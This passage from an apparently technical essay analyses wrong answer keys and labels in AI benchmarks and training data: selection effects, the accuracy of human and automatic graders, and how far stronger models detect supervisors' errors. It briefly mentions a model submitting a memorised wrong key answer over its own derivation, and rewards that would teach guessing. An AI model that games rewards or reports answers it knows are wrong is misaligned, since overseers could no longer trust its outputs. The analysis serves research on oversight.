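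Models' scores are hard to reconcile with 26% of the keys being wrong. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking of 1 September 2026, the best model scored 95.45%, which corresponds to matching the key on 189 questions. If 51 of the keys (26%) were wrong, the model would have had to give the key's wrong answer on at least 42 of those questions. It could have memorised the questions and answers, since they have been public for years. More likely, the keyed option is still the best of the four in most of the questions that the audit counted as defective. The high score doesn't prove that fewer than 5% of the keys are wrong either, because a model can share or memorise some of the mistakes.

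### Difficulty or selection by model failure

The simplest explanation for these errors is that it is harder to write correct answer keys for hard questions. A writer has more chances to make a mistake in a ten-page derivation than in a definition, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it. FutureHouse instead attributes the errors to how questions are selected. Even if writers are no more careless than usual, a benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will accumulate wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the key is wrong.

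The size of this effect depends on how good the models are. Suppose writers submit 1,000 draft questions and 50 have wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the 950 correctly keyed drafts, so only 190 of those remain. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 miskeyed drafts remain as well, and 50 of the 240 surviving questions (21%) have wrong labels. In general, if a share e₀ of the drafts have wrong keys and models answer a share c of the others correctly, the error rate after selection is

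e = e₀ / (e₀ + (1 − e₀)(1 − c))

| Correctly keyed drafts that models answer (c) | Wrong labels after selection, if e₀ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

If a draft is kept only when several models all get it wrong, c is the share that at least one of them answers correctly, which is higher than any single model's accuracy. The rates in the table are slightly too high, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the writer, and the filter then removes the wrongly keyed question. Even so, an ordinary error rate among the drafts could produce the 18% to 29% error rate found in Humanity's Last Exam if models could answer around 80% or 90% of the correctly keyed drafts. The same calculation applies when a developer trains a model only on questions it currently gets wrong.

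Such selection can't explain the errors in FrontierMath. In 2024 models solved less than 2% of its problems, so discarding those would have left the error rate almost unchanged. Difficulty and insufficient checking are more likely causes. However, the share of faulty problems was no higher in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, so errors don't simply increase with difficulty. Faulty problems in Tier 4 do seem harder to repair, since Epoch had to remove 7 of the 19, compared with only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3.

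GPQA is evidence that difficulty alone needn't lead to many wrong keys. Its questions are at graduate level, and about 3.5% of the Diamond keys are in doubt, compared with 18% to 29% in the overlapping subjects of Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA also favoured questions that most non-experts failed, which by itself would have let in more wrong keys. But it required two experts to reach the keyed answer independently, while reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could skip a long check. Because of this difference in expert checking, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting questions that models failed. The exam's organisers could isolate it by auditing a sample of the drafts that models had answered correctly. If those had far fewer wrong keys than the accepted questions, the selection would be responsible.

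Selecting questions that models fail can also help find errors, if someone checks the failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions in total and reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The others were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. A benchmark made from all the failed questions without this review would have included both wrong keys.

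Mathematicians who met in Leipzig in May 2026 combined selection with this kind of checking. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 contributors wrote research-level questions and submitted each to five models. A question advanced only if at most three models matched the contributor's answer, a milder filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The contributors then had to write out a full solution, and several found their own mistakes in doing so. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. An AI review of the finished collection flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor wording changes and three removals. During later rounds of testing, the contributors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

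By September 2026, at least one model had matched the key on 99 of the 100 remaining questions. The answers were still unpublished, and the contributors had tried to choose answers that nobody could guess, so most of these matches are strong evidence that the key is right. A few keys may still be wrong where a model made the same mistake as the contributor.

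## How accurate crowdworkers, experts and automatic graders are

Benchmark creators usually check an answer key before releasing it, and outsiders can audit it afterwards. Labels made during training often go to the model without a second check, so the best guide to their error rate, e, is the accuracy of whoever made them. If someone answers 1,000 questions for a training set and gets 200 wrong, e is 20%.

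When a model writes the answers and the labeller only judges whether they are true, it helps to know what share of the false answers the labeller catches, as well as the labeller's overall accuracy. If 95% of the answers are true, a labeller who approves all of them without reading them is 95% accurate but misses every false one.

### Answering exam questions

The lowest human score on MMLU comes from the paper that introduced it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, reported that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If the workers knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

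k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.345

and k is about 0.13. They knew roughly one answer in eight, and about two thirds of their labels would have been wrong.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, got much better answers from five participants hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI. They were testing whether people can supervise a model that knows things they don't, and had the same people work alone for comparison. Working alone, each participant answered 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions without web access or any other help, and their average accuracy was 57.2%. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

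That average leaves out the best of the five participants, who scored 84%. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person because the experiment needed people who lacked the model's knowledge. That reason doesn't apply when estimating labelling accuracy, and with all five included the average is about 63%. The spread matters as much as the average, since the best participant would have produced 16 wrong labels in every hundred and the other four an average of about 43. Errors in the MMLU key, which affect about 2% of labels, can explain very little of these error rates.

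Expert accuracy on MMLU is less certain, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their figure of 89.8% rather than measuring it. Where they could, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile of the original exam, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. For the other subjects they made an educated guess. A typical professional would presumably score lower under exam conditions, but one who labels data for a living can look things up.

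Experts do much worse on harder questions. On the full GPQA set, they answered 65% correctly. Even allowing for some faulty questions and answer keys, a single expert's unchecked answer to a question this hard is a poor label.

### Judging whether a statement is true

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measured how well people check a chatbot's facts. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference. Then 475 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, judged the same sentences after a short tutorial and a quiz, and they could search the web. Their individual verdicts matched the reference 75.1% of the time.

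The earlier raters worked fast, at about 25 sentences an hour. In a later wave, people from the same pool reached 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the later raters also seem to have worked more slowly, averaging 13 sentences an hour across that wave's four experiments. Some of those experiments gave raters extra material to read, which may account for part of the difference.

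OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar figure for newer text. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts, then had people judge the same claims independently. The people agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of the claims. If each claim is either correct or incorrect, either the people or the grader must have been wrong on each of the other 25%. OpenAI inspected these disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. If the grader was right in more than half of them, people were wrong on more than 12.5% of all the claims, plus any on which both were wrong.

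People miss factual errors most often in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some responses sound authoritative and others hesitant. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked whether each response contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, with median pay above £13 an hour. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out responses where the model refused to answer.

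| Style of the response | Crowdworkers reported an error in | Researchers found an error in | Share of errors caught, at most | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 16% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 22% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 5% |

The last two columns follow from the first two percentages, assuming the researchers' judgements were right. On that assumption, crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the errors in ordinary text, and fewer if any of the errors they reported weren't real. At least 16% of their labels were also wrong, because they passed so many more responses than they should have.

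The researchers' 300 responses covered five styles, so each of their percentages probably rests on about 60 responses or fewer. With so few, the true rate in authoritative text could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. Even 15% is several times the 2.2% that the crowdworkers reported. For hesitant text, the difference between 7.1% and 12.5% could easily be due to chance.

Current models make fewer factual errors than those of 2023. OpenAI measured a rate of wrong claims 65% lower in GPT-5's reasoning version than in its predecessor, o3. But the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to notice, and the more confidently a model writes, the less its tone helps a labeller spot them. Training on human labels can make this worse, because a model can gain approval by sounding certain. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of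 human preference data and sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality.

The crowdworkers also let a response's relevance affect how they judged its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, although their instructions were to judge its facts regardless of the request. They probably formed a low opinion of the whole response and carried it over to the facts.

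### Slips, shared mistakes and majority votes

Tone affects many labellers in the same way, so using more labellers may not help. Having more labellers does help with slips, such as a misread sentence, because the next person is unlikely to make the same one, but not with a misconception that most labellers share, perhaps from reading the same misleading web page.

Take three labellers who judge true-or-false statements, each with 80% accuracy, and record the majority's verdict. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

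0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, which cuts the error rate roughly in half. More labellers would cut it further, but only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. The middle column below shows the results if all labellers get the same 10% of statements wrong and make enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring each one's accuracy down to 80%.

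| Labellers who vote | Independent mistakes | Half of each labeller's mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, seven labellers are only as accurate as three fully independent ones, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 90%. Majority voting can also lower accuracy on misleading questions. If only 40% of labellers would judge a statement correctly, a majority vote of three will be right only 35% of the time.

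Real labellers share a large part of their mistakes. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence in their first wave, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have reached about 90%. If all raters get a share s of the sentences wrong, as in the middle column, and make independent mistakes on the others, the two measured accuracies fit an s of about 19%, with each rater about 93% accurate on the remaining sentences. On these assumptions, roughly three quarters of a typical rater's mistakes were shared.

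The real division can't be that clean, since some sentences will have misled most raters but not all. Errors in the reference verdicts would also look like shared mistakes, because raters who all gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the reference verdicts by hand and found them very accurate, so such errors probably explain only a small part of the 19%.

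Voting also took a lot of rater time for a gain of 5.5 points. At the first wave's pace, five or six verdicts took about 13 minutes in total. One rater from the later wave took perhaps five minutes and was more accurate than the whole panel.

After a developer combines labels by voting, most of the remaining errors are ones that labelers share. Voting therefore lowers e but leaves the patterned errors that a model can most easily learn to reproduce.

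### Labellers who consult a model

In the main part of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants could question an AI assistant built by Anthropic before they answered. This 2022 model alone scored between 57.2% and 65.6% on MMLU, depending on how the researchers prompted it. The four participants whose results were counted averaged 75.4% with its help, which was 18 points more than they scored alone and also higher than the model's best score.

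The gain was larger on QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, which could find the relevant passage. On both tests they saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that labellers of new questions don't get. This may have taught participants when to trust the model, although their scores rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

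People who consult the same model may copy the same mistakes. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people had worked alone, but by only 2.6 points when they had used the model. On QuALITY, the gain was larger with the model (9.2 points) than without it (1.4 points). This may be because participants could check the model's claims against the story on QuALITY but had nothing to check them against on MMLU. Each condition had only 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

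The participants' confidence was a poor guide to which MMLU labels to keep. On 84 of the 100 questions, the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the method allowed, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A developer who kept only those labels would still have about 16 wrong ones.

Leading models now do better on MMLU than these participants did with help, so people who check such a model's answers have less to add and are more likely to convince themselves of a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues studied such a setting. Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searches the web, agreed with the reference on 87.7% of sentences, well above the crowdworkers. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it agreed on only 60.5%, and people did better. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a vote of the crowdworkers elsewhere raised overall agreement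 to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried different ways of helping raters with those 280 sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% where the AI was right, compared with 71% unaided, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations still improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. But by the later wave, when unaided raters had become more accurate, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

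### Automatic graders

Automatic graders for mathematics can mark correct answers wrong because the same quantity can be written in many forms. This happens even though matching a model's answer to the one in the key seems easier than fact-checking. In one problem about a cone, the key gives the height as 1/2 + √93/6, and a model answered (3 + √93)/6. The two are equal, but a grader called Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong.

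Omni-MATH, a 2024 set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, has its own grader, Omni-Judge, a small language model trained to grade answers to those problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up the problems and compared Omni-Judge with a newer grader, GPT-5 mini. They set aside 247 problems that can't be graded by comparing final answers, such as requests for a proof. On GPT-5's answers to the other 4,181, the two graders disagreed 338 times. Two mathematicians with doctoral-level training examined 100 of those disagreements. Leaving out 14 in which the problem or its key was faulty, they judged Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

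That percentage describes only the disputed answers, which made up 8% of the total. To estimate how often each grader's verdicts were wrong overall, the cases with faulty keys have to go back in, because a verdict based on a wrong key is still a wrong label. Omni-Judge was wrong in 86 of the 100 sampled disagreements and GPT-5 mini in 12. Applied to all 338 disagreements, and divided by 4,181 answers, these shares give

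Omni-Judge: 0.86 × 338 / 4,181 = 7.0%

GPT-5 mini: 0.12 × 338 / 4,181 = 1.0%

Both are lower bounds, apart from sampling error, because the mathematicians didn't examine the 3,843 answers on which the graders agreed. The graders may have made the same mistake on some of them.

Faulty problems or answer keys explain 9 of GPT-5 mini's 12 wrong verdicts, but only 5 of Omni-Judge's. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the full solution. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong, following its instruction to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge marked it right after wrongly concluding that it matched the key. As graders get better at comparing answers, errors in the key account for a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

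A grader's mistakes may barely change a model's overall score. GPT-5 scored 84.5% when graded by GPT-5 mini and 83.5% when graded by Omni-Judge, a difference of about 44 answers. The two graders disagreed on 338 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The errors nearly cancel in the average, but they would not cancel in training, because each verdict rewards or penalises a particular answer.

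The choice of grader mattered more on hard problems. The two graders' scores for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter. Checking whether two expressions are equivalent can be difficult. For one problem, the mathematicians needed help from several language models to prove that a model's short formula equaled the sum in the answer key.

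Even the better grader failed when a problem could not be answered. Of 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 correctly responded to 28 by saying it needed the missing figure or other information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, the model would learn to guess instead of saying that information is missing.

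### Who labels training data now

Developers have recently described using both people and models for labelling. OpenAI lists public web data, data from partners, and information from users and "human trainers and researchers" among the sources for GPT-5, but does not say how the labelling work was divided between them. Jain and colleagues report that AI raters are increasingly used, but that people still provide data to train those raters and judgements to evaluate them.

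To build its fact-checker, Google DeepMind paid people from a skilled pool to write demonstrations in which they split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence, quoted it and gave a verdict. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini on these demonstrations. The same people compared pairs of outputs to train a second model, which chose the explanations that raters later saw. Once trained, the fact-checker could label sentences without a person looking at each one.

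With this arrangement, people's mistakes still affect the labels, but indirectly, through the demonstrations. One crowdworker's misconception affects only the items that person labels, but if it gets into the demonstrations, the AI rater may repeat it on every similar item. The rater also keeps the most common verdict from many samples, which removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. Jain and colleagues used 50 samples per sentence, and the verdicts were still wrong 12.3% of the time.

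When a question has a stored answer, there may be no labeller during training. For example, the reward for Claude Opus 4.6 on the triangle problem depended on a label of 48 that a person or machine had recorded earlier. The error rate in such cases depends on both the stored answer and the program that compares responses with it, so a developer has to measure the accuracy of both. Results from studies with paid volunteers can't replace that measurement, because a company's labellers may be better trained or have less time.

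## Which wrong labels the stronger model knows to be wrong

To estimate the detectable share, d, an auditor has to find out what a particular model believes about the questions with wrong labels. The auditor usually starts by having the model answer every question and listing the labels that its answers contradict. The disagreement rate, R, is the share of all labels that end up on this list. R is easy to measure, but it mixes the supervisor's mistakes with the model's.

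### Why disagreement is not detection

Let r be the chance that the model rejects a wrong label, and let f now stand for the chance that it rejects a right one. Then

R = e × r + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the model rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. It rejects 40 of the 50 wrong labels, but also about 48 of the 950 right ones. R is 8.75%, and only 46% of the rejected labels are wrong. If a developer replaced every rejected label with the model's answer, the dataset would have at least about 58 wrong labels instead of 50.

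The next table gives the share of rejected labels that are wrong for other values of e and f, with r still at 80%.

| Error rate (e) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 25% | 8% |
| 5% | 81% | 46% | 17% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

A model's disagreement with a label is weaker evidence that the label is wrong when the dataset has fewer wrong labels. About 2% of MMLU's labels seem to be wrong, so a model that rejected only 5% of the right labels would still be mistaken in about three out of four disagreements.

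We can't calculate the three unknowns from R alone, because we have only one equation. An R of 8.75% would also result if every label were right and the model were wrong about 8.75% of them. But R sets a ceiling on the detectable rate, D, since a model that confidently believes the correct answer will normally reject a wrong label.

Not every rejection of a wrong label counts as a detection. If the key to a multiple-choice question lists B and the correct answer is C, a model that picks A has rejected the wrong label without knowing the right one. A true-or-false question has no third answer, but the model may still be guessing. So d is usually lower than r. To get from R to D, someone has to judge the disagreements and count how often the model was right.

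### Experts who judge the disagreements

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared model judgments with the recorded labels in four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark whose labels mark whether a text is factually consistent with a source passage. They took 160 random examples from each dataset. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, judged every example under four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and counted a disagreement whenever the average favoured the opposite of the recorded label.

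Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples independently and in random order, without seeing the recorded label or the models' answer. In one example, the source passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels the text inconsistent. The models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent, and the researchers also judged it consistent.

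| Dataset | Text that the label judges | Disagreement rate (R) | Confirmed errors, as a share of all labels | Share of rejected labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries of articles | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

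The last column is calculated from the two before it. Over all four datasets, the models rejected 182 of 640 labels, and the experts confirmed that 84 of those (46%) were wrong. Treating R as the error rate would give more than twice as many errors as the experts confirmed.

Nahum and colleagues report the confirmed errors as the datasets' error rate, which counts as right all 458 labels that the models accepted and the experts never checked. Their figures therefore estimate D at a low confidence threshold, since the models only had to rate the opposite label more likely than not. These figures are lower-bound estimates of e. If 5% of the accepted labels were also wrong, e would be 17% instead of 13%, and the models would have caught 79% of the errors (d). If 15% were wrong, e would be 24% and d would be 55%. The researchers also give 95% confidence intervals to allow for the small samples.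 The lower ends of these intervals for the full datasets' error rates are 3.0% for PAWS, 4.4% for VitaminC, 11.6% for MNBM and 15.8% for BEGIN.

The models didn't have to be more accurate than the labels to find these errors. When a model disagrees with a true-or-false label, exactly one of them is right, so the model is more accurate than the labels only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. That happened only on BEGIN. On the other three datasets, the models were slightly or clearly less accurate than the labels, but they still found between 10 and 27 errors in each set of 160.

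Some of the confirmed errors were hard to judge. The two experts at first agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples (kappa 0.49), and after discussion they agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.85). When an expert changed a verdict, it was usually from consistent to inconsistent (69.3% of changes), because the other expert had spotted a discrepancy that the first had missed.

The researchers also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the examples, with three workers labeling each one. The workers agreed hardly more often than chance (kappa of 0.07), even though the researchers had thrown out 49% of the submissions for faults such as copied text in place of an explanation. Of the examples that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected label. These workers had met only minimal entry requirements, and trained workers might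 do much better. Labels like the ones collected here would have a far higher e than the published datasets, and when a model's label differed from them, the model's label would be right more often.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares existing human labels with those of SAFE, a system that uses a language model to split an answer into single facts and check each with Google searches. SAFE agreed with the crowdsourced labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-checked 100 random disagreements and found SAFE right in 76, the people right in 19 and neither right in 5. Applied to the 28% of facts in dispute, these results suggest that SAFE correctly disputed about 21% of all the labels (D) and that at least 23% were wrong (e). Both figures may be too high, because the people worked from Wikipedia while the researchers searched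 the whole web, so some labels counted as wrong may have been right according to Wikipedia. SAFE also looked its answers up, and a model without search might have known far fewer of them. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of people with a newer web-searching grader, the grader also tended to find more of the real errors.

### Flagging labels from patterns across many models

With results from dozens of models, an auditor can find suspicious questions without reading the answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses only a table of which models the grader marked right on which questions. Models that do well on other questions should also do well on a sound one. If the answer key is wrong, the strongest models tend to give the true answer and be marked wrong, while weaker ones sometimes give the keyed answer by mistake. Success on that question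 is then linked to failure on others. The paper measures this with the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two right-or-wrong results are linked, and flags the questions with the lowest average correlation.

Reviewers, most of them specialists in the subject, looked at the 50 most anomalous questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of real flaws, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had one. The reviewers also counted ambiguous questions and grading faults as flaws, so 84% isn't the share of wrong labels. The keyed answer to one question in MMLU's clinical knowledge section is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, which is false. But in a GSM8K problem about popsicles, the question and key were both fine, and the fault was that the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

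Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, review the first 100 questions of GSM8K directly. People found about 30 of the questions flawed. Of these, 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The researchers report a precision of 98% for o1's flags. With only 30 flaws to find, a single false flag would bring precision below 97%, so the figure may be the share of the 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

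The method can't detect a wrong key that every model contradicts or every model matches, because it relies on differences between models. Precision rose as the researchers added more models from more developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Near-unanimous disagreement with the key can be found without calculating correlations. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Flagging only questions with this much agreement is rarely mistaken, but it finds very few wrong labels. All 37 models missed the keyed answer on 160 questions, but their answers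 were usually split.

### How many known errors a model finds

None of these studies measures r, because nobody knows how many wrong labels the models accepted. To measure r, an auditor needs a set of errors that people found without the model's help.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models of early 2026 could find faults in 50 bioinformatics tasks from a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software. Experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, and the researchers split those revisions into 24 separate issues. Given the materials for each task, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues (54.2%), and the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified 8. Together the five models found 20 (83.3%).

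If the models had missed issues independently, their separate results imply that the five together would have found about 23 of the 24. They found 20, which suggests that some issues are hard for all of them, though 24 is a small sample. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including duplicates, compared with 66 from Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Accepting any model's objection raises r in the formula, but it also raises f.

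The experts' list was incomplete. In one task, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revisions did not change it. Tu and colleagues therefore treat a match with the experts as a measure of agreement, not of precision.

These percentages don't carry over directly to factual labels. Many of the issues were incomplete instructions or overly strict scoring rules, and the models could read the reference program, which gave them more to check than a bare label would. But the study suggests that an audit relying on one model can miss many errors. If a single model finds 54% of the errors, its count must be nearly doubled to give e.

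### Mistakes that models share

The stronger model misses a wrong label when it makes the same mistake as the supervisor. This is most likely when the supervisor is also a language model, because language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models both missed the keyed answer, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers.

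For example, suppose a weaker model has produced 100 wrong labels and a stronger one answers 50 of the questions correctly. If it follows the MMLU average on the other 50, it repeats the wrong label 30 times and picks a different wrong answer 20 times. It then rejects 70 of the 100 labels, so r is 70%, but d is at most 50%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more accurate models share more mistakes. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Very accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the paper corrects for this as Cohen's kappa does, by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy that make mistakes independently. Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given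 the probabilities each assigns to the options.

Goel and colleagues also trained models with seven to nine billion parameters on labels from smaller models and measured how much they improved. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its initial mistakes differed more from the smaller model's (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for them. Two pairs with the same capability gap can therefore differ in how much the stronger model gets right that the weaker one gets wrong.

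Both papers treat the answer key as correct, which probably exaggerates how many mistakes the best models share. When a key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the comparison counts it as a shared mistake. Suppose that 2% of the keys are wrong, that both models know the answers to those questions, and that they agree on half of their real mistakes. If both miss the key on 22% of questions, they appear to agree on 12 of every 22 mistakes, or 55%. For a better pair that both miss the key on only 6%, the figure is 4 in 6, or 67%, even though they still agree on only half of their real mistakes. Some of the apparent convergence on the same errors may therefore come from models giving the same correct answers.

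The size of this effect depends on the dataset. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main reason these models erred together.

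Shared mistakes also make a majority vote of models a poor test of labels. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority matched the answer key on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. Checking every label that the majority disagreed with would mean reviewing 15.7% of the labels, most of which are probably right. At least one model matched the key on 98.4% of questions, so checking only the labels that all 15 models disagreed with would reduce the share to 1.6%, but it would miss any wrong label that even one model happened to match.

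This kind of evidence is about mistakes that models share with each other. People and models learn some misconceptions from the same sources, but how often models repeat human labellers' mistakes has to be measured separately.

### Wrong keys that models learned in training

A model can also fail to reject a wrong label because it saw the answer key in training. In the seven most error-prone subjects they examined, Gema and colleagues found that models generally scored lower on the faulty questions. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, matched the key on 93% of the sound virology questions but on only about 60% of virology questions overall, so it must have disagreed with the key on most of the faulty ones. Professional law and formal logic were exceptions to the general drop in scores, and the researchers suspected that models had memorised the answers in those subjects.

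The evidence for this suspicion is weak for law. Of the 18 faulty law questions in the sample, 11 had more than one correct option, and only 2 had a wrong option marked as correct in the key. A model that had never seen the benchmark could match the key on many of those 11 by giving a correct answer. The evidence is stronger for formal logic, because the researchers describe many of its answers as incorrect, and a model could have seen those answers on the public website they came from.

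A clearer test would use only keys with patternless errors, such as copying slips. A model that knows the correct answer should almost never match such a key, and a model guessing among four options should match it about a quarter of the time. A model that matched 80% of them would almost certainly have seen the key. When a model has seen the key, comparing its final answers with the key underestimates D, because the model may know the correct answer and still submit the key's, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it derived 24 and submitted 48.

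Training can also teach a model the supervisor's habits without exposing it to the test answers. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on the original labels of other examples from their four datasets. Too many of those examples were labeled inconsistent. On the test examples where experts had corrected the label, 58% of the texts were actually consistent, but the fine-tuned model classified only 36% of them as consistent. It ranked second of nine models against the original labels and eighth against the corrected ones. GPT-4, which had no such training, moved from third to first. A model trained on a supervisor's labels is therefore a poor choice for auditing them.

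### Confidence, repeated samples and rewording

Models reject labels with varying degrees of confidence, and Nahum and colleagues found that the confident rejections were more often right. When the models gave more than 95% probability to the opposite label, over two thirds of the labels were wrong. That is still a lot of mistakes for answers held with 95% confidence, but some shortfall is to be expected even from a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities. The recorded label is also evidence, and usually good evidence. If the model thinks a true-or-false label is wrong with probability c, and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's, then

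chance that the label is wrong = c × e / (c × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e))

| Error rate (e) | c = 90% | c = 95% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 28% | 67% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| 13% | 57% | 74% | 94% |

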